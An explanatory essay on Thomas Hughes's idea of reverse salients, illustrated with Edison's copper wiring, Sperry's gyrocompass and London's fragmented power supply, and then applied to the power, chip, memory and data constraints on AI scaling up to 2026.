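# Thomas Hughes's reverse salients and the bottlenecks in AI scaling

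## What did Hughes mean by a reverse salient?

A reverse salient is a technical or social part of a system that has fallen behind the others and keeps the system from growing further until someone corrects it. The American historian Thomas P. Hughes (1923–2014) set out the idea in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification between 1880 and 1930 whose fourth chapter is titled "Reverse Salients and Critical Problems". His cases were light bulbs, power lines and ships' compasses. The idea also fits AI scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computation, data and money to train and run models. Scaling needs electricity, chips, data and institutions able to use the results, and these do not all grow at the same pace. Writers on AI usually call the slowest one a bottleneck and rarely mention Hughes.

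Hughes took his first degree in engineering and his doctorate in European history, and he taught for many years at the University of Pennsylvania. The memorial tributes in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes* credit him with twelve books and a good part of the field's vocabulary. He edited a 1987 collection, *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, with the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch. The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* recounts that the three editors wanted scholars to treat invention as both shaping and shaped by institutions, politics and culture.

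Hughes studied large technical systems, meaning machines together with the firms, laws, finance and people that make them work. *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his book *American Genesis*, lists brokerage houses and consulting engineers as well as dynamos and dams among the parts of the electricity business that Samuel Insull ran in Chicago. Such systems go through overlapping phases, which Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, list as invention, expansion, growth, momentum and style. By momentum Hughes meant the tendency of a big system to hold its course once organizations have committed money, skills and staff to it. Style is the form a technology takes in a particular country or region.

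### The dent in the line at Verdun

Hughes got the term from a college history class. In an interview with American Heritage, *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (1985), he recalled an instructor describing the First World War battle of Verdun, where German troops had pushed a deep bulge into an otherwise even French line. In military language, a salient is a stretch of front that juts toward the enemy, and the matching dent in the enemy's line is a reverse salient. The one at Verdun endangered the French position, so the French concentrated their efforts there.

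Hughes preferred "reverse salient" to "bottleneck", which he called "too rigid, too simple". He thought technological change looked much more like a military front, which moves forward in some places and falls back in others, than like liquid leaving a bottle. He also pointed out that a dent in the front is visible only when you look at the rest of the line. Someone who examined Verdun through a microscope would ask what the problem was. The term therefore describes a component's position relative to its neighbours, and a component can become a reverse salient without getting any worse.

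Hughes's standard example was the filament in Thomas Edison's electric lamp. Early filaments did not last, and until Edison fixed that, nobody could develop the rest of the lighting system, however good the generators were. In *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, published in Invention & Technology, Hughes quotes Edison's explanation that lamps and dynamos had to suit each other because, in a sense, "all the parts form one machine". The article also illustrates the gap between a promising part and a working system. In October 1878, Edison told the New York *Sun* that he had solved the main problems of electric lighting, at least a year before he did. He promised 500,000 bulbs for downtown New York, but four years later his system supplied 12,843, all within a few blocks of Wall Street.

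When American Heritage asked for a present-day example, Hughes gave the Apple Macintosh. Apple had pushed the computer ahead of the software people needed to make full use of it, so the software was the reverse salient.

### One improvement upsets another part

Hughes developed his general model while writing a biography of Elmer Sperry, an American inventor of automatic controls. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) treats the whole ship as the system and Sperry's gyrocompass of 1910 as one component, which lets him trace how the invention came about. Earlier accounts had treated the gyrocompass as an isolated invention.

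From the middle of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced sails with steam engines and wooden hulls with iron ones, and later added electric motors and lights. Each change improved the ship. But a magnetic compass works by lining up with the earth's magnetic field, and the iron hull and the motors produced magnetic fields of their own, so the same compass that had guided wooden ships began to give false readings.

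At about the same time, better guns and gunpowder let warships fire over longer distances, which made the false readings matter more. A one-degree error in bearing puts a shell about 35 metres off target at two kilometres and about 175 metres off at ten. So two separate improvements had turned an adequate component into a reverse salient.

Sperry and other inventors learned of the trouble and turned it into what Hughes calls a critical problem, which is a reverse salient restated as a definite problem that inventors, engineers or managers can try to solve. An inventor could choose to ask how to cancel out the ship's own magnetism or how to find direction without magnetism. The gyrocompass does the latter. It depends on the earth's rotation, so the ship's magnetic fields do not disturb it. An arms race supplied the research money, and several inventors had working versions by the eve of the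 First World War.

Inventors found reverse salients partly by following new patents. As a young man, Sperry waited eagerly for each issue of the Patent Office's gazette, according to the article in Invention & Technology, because a cluster of new patents showed where other inventors had found something to fix. Patents on arc lighting rose from eight in 1878 to sixty-two in 1882, and Sperry started in that field. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes researchers and businesses across the electrical industry paying similarly close attention to whatever blocked progress at the time.

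Solving the critical problem does not usually end the process. Hughes argues that deliberate changes to some components often cause unintended malfunctions in others, which call for further changes. This continues as long as people keep improving the system. If it reached equilibrium, the opportunities for invention would disappear. The next obstacle may not be technical. Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had invested skill and capital, so he often had to create a company as well as a device.

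### What copper cost Edison

Edison's first power systems used direct current, which flows one way along the wire. *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept* (Dedehayir, 2009), drawing on *Networks of Power*, identifies their most notable reverse salient as the cost of distributing electricity beyond a certain range. Edison could reduce this problem, which came mostly from the copper the wires required, but he could not eliminate it.

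A wire loses power as heat. The loss equals the square of the current times the wire's resistance (I²R), and the current equals the power sent divided by the voltage (P/V). Suppose a station sends 11 kilowatts, enough for roughly a hundred lamps of the period, at 110 volts, and its owners will accept a loss of 10 percent. The current is 100 amperes, so the wires can have a resistance of at most 0.11 ohms, since 100² × 0.11 gives 1,100 watts. Doubling the voltage to 220 cuts the current to 50 amperes, and the wires can then have a resistance of 0.44 ohms for the same loss. Wires with four times the resistance over the same distance have a quarter of the cross-sectional area, so they need a quarter of the copper.

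Edison could not just double the voltage, because his lamps would have burned out. His three-wire system instead used two generators in series to put 220 volts between two outer wires, with a third wire running from the point between the generators. Each lamp sat between the middle wire and one of the outer wires, so it still received 110 volts. When the two sides carry equal loads, no current flows in the middle wire, and the two outer wires together need a quarter of the copper used in the old system. A middle wire of the same size as each outer wire adds an eighth, for a total of three eighths.

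This large saving is limited when customers live further away. Doubling the distance doubles the length of the wires, and their cross-sectional area must also double to keep the resistance down, so they need four times as much copper.

| Line carrying 11 kilowatts with a 10 percent loss | Copper at 1 km | Copper at 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Two wires, 110 volts | 5.6 tonnes | 22.4 tonnes |
| Three equal wires, 110 volts at the lamp | 2.1 tonnes | 8.4 tonnes |

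The three-wire system lowered the copper cost at every distance, but the cost still grew with the square of the distance. A company could now reach about 1.6 kilometres with the copper that once reached one. Edison also tried storage batteries and other arrangements of generators. Dedehayir reports that all these measures helped but did not fully correct the reverse salient.

The underlying problem was that the line had to run at the lamp's voltage. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, removed this constraint because a transformer can raise or lower its voltage. A station could send power out at 2,200 volts, and a transformer near the customer could bring it down to 110. At twenty times the voltage, the line needs one four-hundredth of the copper. The 5.6 tonnes become 14 kilograms, a wire so thin that in practice a company would hang a thicker one to stop it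 from breaking. The copper needed still grows with the square of the distance, but it starts so low that a station is no longer confined to serving its own neighbourhood.

Alternating current required different generators and a network built around transformers, so it was a new system rather than a repair to Edison's. It soon had its own reverse salient, the lack of a good motor, which all well-informed inventors knew about by the mid-1880s. According to the article in Invention & Technology, Nikola Tesla and four others, working in the United States, Germany and Sweden, patented suitable motors and generators almost simultaneously. This convergence is decent evidence that people in the industry could see the lag at the time, and that it is not just a pattern Hughes imposed afterwards.

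### Conservative and radical inventions

Hughes called an invention conservative if it repairs or improves an existing system, as the three-wire system did, and radical if it starts a new one, as alternating current did. In the American Heritage interview he linked reverse salients mainly to conservative inventions, which he expected from large corporations overseeing an established technology. Dedehayir, who also draws on Hughes's 1987 essay "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems," writes that people first try to correct a reverse salient within the system, and that if this fails, only a radical invention can resolve it, which creates a new system.

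Whether an invention counts as conservative or radical depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The gyrocompass repaired an existing system, the ship, which should make it conservative. Yet Hughes describes Sperry's inventive work as radical, and Sperry said he preferred problems that promised 95 percent breakthroughs to those that allowed 5 percent refinements. Both descriptions can be right, because the gyrocompass was a better component for a navy but threatened the whole business of a firm that made magnetic compasses.

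A radical invention does not always replace the older technology entirely. According to the reading of Hughes in *What's Old Is New Again*, the contest between alternating and direct current ended in a universal system that combined them, which limited the losses of cities that had already paid for direct-current equipment.

### When the part that lags is a government

In the early twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system with a few large stations and low costs, while London's supply was fragmented. Hughes counts 65 electrical utilities in greater London and 70 generating stations, which averaged a little over 5,000 kilowatts each. They used 49 different types of supply system, with ten frequencies, 32 voltage levels for transmission and 24 for distribution. A Londoner might make toast, work in an office and read at home with a different kind of electricity each time. Costs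 were high, and people used little electricity. Understanding Society, summarizing *Networks of Power*, connects the failure to build a large, rational system with London's impeded industrial development, at a time when Chicago's output was growing fast.

Hughes found the cause in the laws on electricity supply that Parliament passed from 1882 onward, which protected the authority of parishes, vestries and counties. If a company had its power plant in one district and its transformers in another, neither local government could regulate it or buy it out, so the law kept the systems small. The Institution of Electrical Engineers complained of "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Hughes had also considered bad machines and bad engineers, but the evidence didn't support either explanation. British physics was strong, and the newer universities taught electrical engineering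 about as well as those in Germany and the United States. Careful engineers had designed the small stations and bought equipment from all three countries.

This looks like a reverse salient that called for legislation rather than engineering. Hughes does not use the term for it in the 1991 essay, where he writes of a British "lag". Still, it is fair to apply his concept to London's local boundaries, since Dedehayir reads him as counting organizations among the parts that can fall behind. Including organizations makes the concept broader than the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's "imbalances", which arise between the technical parts of a machine or process. Hughes also came close to this use when he told American Heritage that the Soviet Union had "so many technological reverse salients" because organizing so large and varied a country was technically and politically overwhelming.

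One can still reasonably object to calling the parish boundaries a reverse salient. In that interview Hughes described the British case as a culture defending itself against a technology that did not suit its values. The parishes did not want a regional power system. Their boundaries look like a reverse salient only to someone who already wants the system to grow, as the engineers did and many local politicians did not. The same dispute can arise over almost any social reverse salient, because laws and institutions usually serve some purpose besides helping a technology expand.

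### Why a bottleneck may need no repair

Some authors use "bottleneck" and "reverse salient" interchangeably, but Dedehayir distinguishes them by whether anyone needs more from the system. A bottleneck limits the system's current output, and people can leave it alone if that output is satisfactory. A reverse salient also limits the system, but it holds back growth that people are trying to achieve, so they have to correct it.

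Edison's copper shows the difference between a bottleneck and a reverse salient. Imagine a company that profitably lights a few crowded blocks with direct current and has no wish to expand. The price of copper limits its territory and is therefore a bottleneck, but the company has no reason to spend money on the problem. Suppose its directors then decide to sell light to houses two kilometres away. The wires and the price of copper are the same as before, but the 8.4 tonnes that even a three-wire line would need for a hundred lamps at that distance are now a reverse salient. The company must find a cheaper way to carry the current or give up the plan.

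## How can one tell which part is holding a system back?

The easiest system to check is a production line, because all its parts handle the same item. In 1976, Rosenberg illustrated his idea of imbalances with the making of bicycle hubs, an example that Dedehayir retells. Workers formed each hub and then drilled it. Faster forming did not increase the output of hubs until drilling sped up too.

If a factory can form *a* hubs an hour and drill *b*, then:

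output = min(*a*, *b*)

Suppose a workshop can form 10 hubs an hour and drill 6, so it finishes 6 an hour. Doubling the forming speed to 20 leaves the output at 6, and undrilled hubs pile up. Doubling the drilling speed to 12 instead raises the output to 10, and forming becomes the limit. So one way to find the part that holds a system back is to improve each part in turn by the same proportion and see which change raises the output.

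The answer is less clear-cut if one part can do some of another's work, which economists call substitution. Suppose the forming machine can also drill, though slowly, at 3 hubs an hour. Forming 6 hubs takes it 36 minutes, leaving 24 minutes spare. Each extra hub needs 6 minutes of forming and 20 of slow drilling, so the factory gains 24/26 of a hub and finishes about 6.9 an hour. If forming becomes twice as fast, the machine has 42 minutes spare, each extra hub takes 23 minutes, and output rises to about 7.8 an hour.

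| Hubs finished per hour | Forming machine only forms | Forming machine can also drill |
|---|---|---|
| Original machines | 6 | 6.9 |
| Forming twice as fast | 6 | 7.8 |
| Drill twice as fast | 10 | 10 |

The drill is still the better machine to improve, but faster forming now helps too. Even if forming took no time, though, the factory would finish only 9 hubs an hour, 6 from the drill and 3 from the forming machine. In either case, the slow drill is a reverse salient only if the owner wants more hubs.

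### Measuring the lag in personal computers

Most systems are harder to check because their parts do different things and can't all be measured in the same unit. In *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) tried to get around this for the personal computer by comparing games with the processors and graphics chips that ran them. A processor's speed is measured in megahertz, and so is the minimum processor speed a game needs to run properly, so both can go on the same graph. The performance gap in any year is the vertical distance between the two curves, or the performance the hardware offers minus the performance the games require. They did the same for graphics chips, using megabytes of memory.

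Dedehayir and Mäkinen's data covered 1996 to 2006. The processor comparison used 161 data points on chips from Intel and AMD and 1,207 on games. The graphics comparison used 88 on chips from NVIDIA and ATI and 1,083 on games. Games trailed both kinds of hardware in every year. The processor gap widened until 2003, reaching as much as 2,300 megahertz, and then narrowed. The graphics gap grew throughout the period.

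Some of that growth comes from the choice of unit. Graphics memory usually increases by doubling, from 8 megabytes to 16 and then to 32. Suppose new games always needed a quarter of the memory on the best card. The gap would be 24 megabytes when the best card had 32, and 384 when it had 512, although the games would be two doublings behind both times. Dedehayir and Mäkinen accept that the doubling explains part of the result. A ratio, or a lag in years, would have been a safer measure.

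Dedehayir and Mäkinen conclude that games were the reverse salient in the PC's gaming performance, which fits Hughes's remark about the Macintosh and its software. But a gap doesn't show that games held the PC back. They suggest that developers may have restrained their games on purpose, because a game that needs the newest processor can sell only to people who own one. If so, the lagging part was the old computers people still owned, and developers sensibly matched their games to them. Minimum requirements are also a poor guide to what a game can use, since a game that runs on a slow machine may look much better on a fast one.

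Their advice to developers weakens the diagnosis further. They found that the size of the gap did not determine how well games performed as products, and suggested that developers compete on something other than technical performance. If developers could safely leave the gap alone, it was at most a bottleneck.

### A part lags only in relation to a goal

The PC study measured games against the goal of fully using the newest hardware, but a developer who wanted to sell as many copies as possible had a different goal. The same problem of differing goals came up with London's parishes, and it can arise even among engineers working on the same machine.

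The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied ballistic missile guidance in the 1987 collection that Hughes co-edited. According to Dedehayir, MacKenzie identified the gyroscope as the reverse salient, given the aim of making missiles more accurate. As Hughes summarizes the study, the engineer Charles Stark Draper and his laboratory pursued maximum accuracy partly because it was a problem they were good at solving. Laboratory members believed that their own history had biased them towards it, sometimes to the detriment of reliability and cost. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, chose guidance technology that put reliability and cost first. For them, a gyroscope that was accurate enough but broke down or cost too much would have needed a different fix from the one Draper had in mind. MacKenzie also found that improvements in accuracy changed what military planners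 wanted missiles to do, so the goal can change while engineers are still working towards it.

Joerges (1999), in *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*, examined how researchers in Hughes's field wrote about their subject. They rarely defined "system" and often equated it with the organization that ran it, such as the Bell company in the case of American telephones. Users played almost no part in their accounts. They also wrote of systems being born, maturing and surviving, which makes expansion look like a natural process rather than something particular people pursued. Joerges adds that some of this language came from the systems' own managers. A historian who takes both the boundary of the system and its goal from the managers will probably identify whatever problem concerned them as the reverse salient.

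Miao (2024), in *Reverse salient as a nexus of technologies and values in sociotechnical systems*, treats the dependence on values as a subject for study. Miao draws four criteria for a reverse salient from Hughes: the parts must have developed unevenly, the unevenness must harm the system, it must persist, and it must need urgent correction. An observer can check the first three fairly well once the system's purpose is clear, but calling a correction urgent involves a judgement about what matters.

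Miao applies the criteria to lithium-ion batteries, using the themes of conferences and journals to identify which problems the field took seriously. In the 1970s and 1980s, the reverse salient was instability. Exxon gave up on the batteries partly because they seemed prone to fire, and researchers looked for inherently safe materials. After Sony began selling the batteries in 1991, engineers added protective packaging and vents, and manufacturers began to worry about the price and supply of cobalt and lithium. Fires became a more serious problem again from the 2010s, as the batteries got bigger. A camcorder battery of the early 1990s held less than 10 watt-hours, while the average electric car battery after 2010 held about 40,000.

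Mineral supply shows the effect of values more clearly than the fires do. At first the industry mainly asked whether it could get enough cobalt and lithium at a stable price. Later, researchers and policymakers also asked what mining did to local people and ecosystems. A new mine might solve the first problem and worsen the second. A weakness of Miao's method here is that conference topics reflect a field's attention, which a well-publicized accident can draw to a problem no worse than others. Miao also concedes that the reverse salient has no strictly operational definition and has so far mattered more in theory than in practice.

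A defender of Hughes can accept that goals come first and still say that lags are real. Once Edison's successors wanted to reach distant customers, the cost of copper wire was an obstacle, whatever anyone thought of the plan. Historians can also check a manager's account of the goals against budgets, patents and the work of competing inventors. Hughes himself was aware of the issue. He retold MacKenzie's study with approval and concluded from it that there was "more than one best solution".

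This is a good reply to the charge that reverse salients are arbitrary, but it limits what the concept can do. Draper can use the concept to find which component to improve if he wants accuracy, but a government can't use it to decide whether to want accuracy more than reliability. Anyone who says that a part is holding a system back therefore needs to say what the system is supposed to achieve and for whom.

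### Four limits on AI training in one unit

AI scaling allows a more careful measurement, because several of its inputs can be converted into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The research group Epoch AI did this in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a forecast that Sevilla and colleagues published in August 2024. It starts from a definite goal, which is to keep increasing the compute of the largest training runs about fourfold a year. That would lead to a run of roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. The forecast then estimates how large a run each of four inputs would allow. Epoch AI writes of constraints and bottlenecks rather than reverse salients, but an input that falls short of this goal would fit Hughes's definition.

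The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The run planned for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

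To estimate the supply, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity of US data centres would grow by 15 percent a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80 percent of its share into one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, spread over several sites. That is enough for the run, with little to spare.

| Input | Projected supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
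|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays typical of 2024 hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For chips, Epoch AI assumed that production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. It also assumed that one developer would own 10 to 40 percent of the chips and use most of them for training. The middle estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents and a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, though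 that growth reflects better chips as well as more of them.

The estimate for data is much less certain. Data is measured in tokens, which are word fragments or similarly small pieces of an image or recording. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens and expected images, video and audio to add to it. It also assumed that developers would scale model size in proportion to the data. Each token then passes through a larger model, so 30 times the data supports 900 times the compute. Because of this squaring, a fiftyfold range in the number of tokens becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in FLOP.

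Latency is the time signals take to travel within and between chips. A model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time. Developers can make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size this helps little.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips. The ranking is less certain than the feasibility, because the ranges of the estimates for power, chips and data overlap. If the data supply turned out to be near the bottom of its range and the power supply near the middle of its own, data would be the limit instead.

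The inputs can also partly replace one another, like the two machines in the hub factory. A longer run needs less power at any moment, and Epoch AI thought that developers might use AI models to generate more training data. Taking the lowest of the four estimates as the limit would miss some of these substitutions. Using a common unit also builds in a goal, and a developer who mainly wants a cheaper or more reliable product may need to fix something that the table leaves out. Epoch AI did not analyse whether companies would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that runs of this size would require.

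Companies could relieve the shortage of power to some extent by spending more. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, and that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years. Expanding the grid took longer. New transmission lines typically took about ten years, and new power plants in the US waited an average of five years for a connection. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the supply of power would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted in 2024. That assumption leaves out most of what companies might do once a lack of power began to hold them back.

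## Is AI scaling held back by power, chips or data?

Epoch AI left open in 2024 whether companies would pay for scaling, and they have since done so. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the biggest US technology firms to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, roughly 2 percent of US GDP, and put worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. Spending on this scale makes the other shortages easier to see. Any of them counts as a reverse salient here if it holds back the companies' goal of training and running ever more capable models.

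### Waiting for the grid

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

The American grid is growing much more slowly. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that US data centres will add 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 in 2030. It forecasts that new power plants will add only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, rising past 20 by the end of the decade. Homes and factories need some of that capacity too.

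Dependable capacity is the power a grid operator can count on when demand peaks. Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 gigawatts of rated capacity a year, but much less of it is dependable. Solar farms all produce at about the same hours, so another one does little to meet demand on a summer evening, and a four-hour battery can't cover a six-hour shortage by itself. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US grid's dependable capacity to fall below peak demand plus required reserves by 2027. PJM, the largest US grid, fell about 6.5 gigawatts short of its reserve target in its capacity auction for 2027–28.

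Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the US has enough energy and that the problem is connecting it to the grid. Before a new plant can connect, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Gillett blames a first-come, first-served queue that leaves valuable projects stuck behind less important ones.

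Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the queue is no longer the main obstacle, at least in PJM. About 57 gigawatts of projects there have cleared their studies, but about 24 gigawatts with signed agreements have fallen through since 2020, mostly over permits, equipment and financing. Waits for gas turbines and the transformers that go with them have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. A faster queue would therefore leave more projects waiting for turbines, much as a better ship exposed the weakness of its compass.

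The largest developers are bypassing the grid by generating power on site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. The main expense used to be the spare generators that a site without a grid connection needs to stay reliable. Conventional data centres are designed to run 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Meta aims for 99 percent at many of its AI sites, which allows nearly 88 hours, so those sites can do without much of the spare equipment. Meta has designed its campus in Ohio never to connect to PJM.

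Another remedy is to fit more demand onto the existing grid. In Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*, the policy writer Dean Ball cites an estimate by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University that the grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back for about 22 hours a year. Ball thought that would cover roughly five years of growth in AI. On SemiAnalysis's newer forecast, the data centres of 2030 alone would use up all 76 gigawatts, though flexible demand would still delay the shortage.

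### Does power put a ceiling on American AI?

In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, Maryam Cope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that power supply has replaced silicon as the limit on how quickly companies can put new computing capacity to work. Cope's "Watt's Law" is a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, measured in tokens per joule. Faster chips help less if they spend their time waiting for memory or other chips.

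There is some direct evidence that power is holding back AI scaling. In the hub workshop, undrilled hubs piled up in front of the slow drill. The equivalent in AI would be chips waiting for electricity, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips in stock that he could not plug in.

Ho and colleagues disagreed in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. One economic reason to agree is that electricity makes up a small part of a data centre's cost, according to SemiAnalysis's study. Suppose a chip, with its share of the building, costs $10,000 a year and draws 1.7 kilowatts, as in Meta's Llama cluster. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1,200 a year. Doubling the price of power would raise the total cost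 by about a tenth, while waiting a year for a cheap grid connection would leave the chip idle. A company should therefore be willing to pay a lot for power that arrives on time.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Cope accepts that markets can deal with shortages of transformers and transmission eventually, but doubts that competition with China leaves enough time. The main disagreement is therefore over how fast developers can build their own power supply when the grid can't deliver.

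The evidence from 2026 is mixed. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centres planned for that year were delayed or cancelled. SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction building by building, counts 21 gigawatts of additions and says headlines about delays and cancellations are often overblown. It also says that firms such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä have made the turbine shortage far easier to overcome than many feared. But requested start dates for on-site power cluster around 2027 and 2028, so much of this supply is still unproven.

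The optimists seem to have the better argument about the richest companies, whose largest sites have kept doubling in size, though those companies might have grown even faster with more power. The grid is a reverse salient for both large and small firms, but only the large ones can afford to finance private power stations, so smaller firms have to wait for the utility.

### Packaging, then memory

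Making an AI chip begins with wafer production, in which a factory etches circuits onto silicon discs. Advanced packaging then mounts the finished processor on a shared base with high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

The scarcest of the three has changed. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said that the shortage was in packaging capacity rather than in the chips themselves. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI named both packaging and memory as constraints. In October 2025 SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Memory is therefore the most likely to be furthest behind now, although one supplier selling out doesn't show that wafers or packaging are plentiful.

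Manufacturers have been correcting these shortages fairly quickly, but the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, less than the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI projected for the largest training run. To keep up that pace, developers would have to increase the largest run's share of the world's computing power about 1.6-fold a year or keep making the run longer, and neither can go on indefinitely.

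Memory is the bottleneck for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and expects Chinese production to narrow the gap to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but only a ninth of the computing power. Chip performance would then be the next reverse salient. Huawei's long-term answer is to stack circuits vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but its first AI chip to use it won't arrive until 2030.

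### Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia

Hughes compared Chicago with London to find out why cities with access to the same technology built such different power systems. The United States and China allow a similar comparison, since they are pursuing much the same AI technology but face different shortages.

Electricity worries Chinese developers much less. After touring China's AI centres, Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, wrote on X that people everywhere "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say the country's vast construction of power plants could help narrow its gap with the US in AI.

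Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to calculate that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the three buildings in operation held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

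Each 910C does about three quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times as much. The whole site therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as the site.

| Measure | US figure as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| Data centre capacity in gigawatts, end of 2026 | 2.3 |
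| Total computing power | 7 |
| Colossus 2 compared with Horinger | 14 |

The first row comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which counts 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States and more than 24 in China. The second row is Dan Wang's rough figure in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Together they suggest that a gigawatt of data centre capacity supports about three times as much computing in the United States as in China. Less efficient chips explain only part of this difference, because the capacity figures also include data centres that do no AI work.

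Cheap power can partly make up for weak chips, since a developer can run more of them, but only if enough chips have been produced. Epoch AI adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

US export controls are partly responsible for China's lag. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that they restrict the methods Huawei most needs to scale up. Washington intends the controls to hold China back, whereas London's parishes held back a system as a side effect of protecting their own authority. The chip shortage is a reverse salient for Huawei, but the think tank CFR considers it a policy success and wants the controls kept. CFR estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or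 2029.

### After the text runs out

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that the company first lacked ideas, then computing power, and then good data once it had exhausted what it had, according to *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By mid-2026 computing power was again the main limit.

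Better data selection is one of two corrections that help explain why the shortage of text did not stop progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newer datasets drew on broader collections of web pages and used better extraction and filtering. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and were scored on fairly easy tests, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

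The second correction is for models to produce their own training material. Developers can train a model on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A mathematics problem with a checkable answer can yield thousands of useful attempts without new human writing. But each attempt takes computing power, so this method eases the data shortage while increasing demand for chips and electricity. It also works best where answers are easy to check.

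### Better algorithms and the demand for compute

Algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a model gains from a given amount of compute, could relieve all these shortages at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that it rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed a 27-megawatt cluster one year would need 4.5 megawatts the next, on the same chips and over the same time. A developer who couldn't buy more chips would gain more in a year from better algorithms than it would from the fourfold growth in compute that Epoch AI projected.

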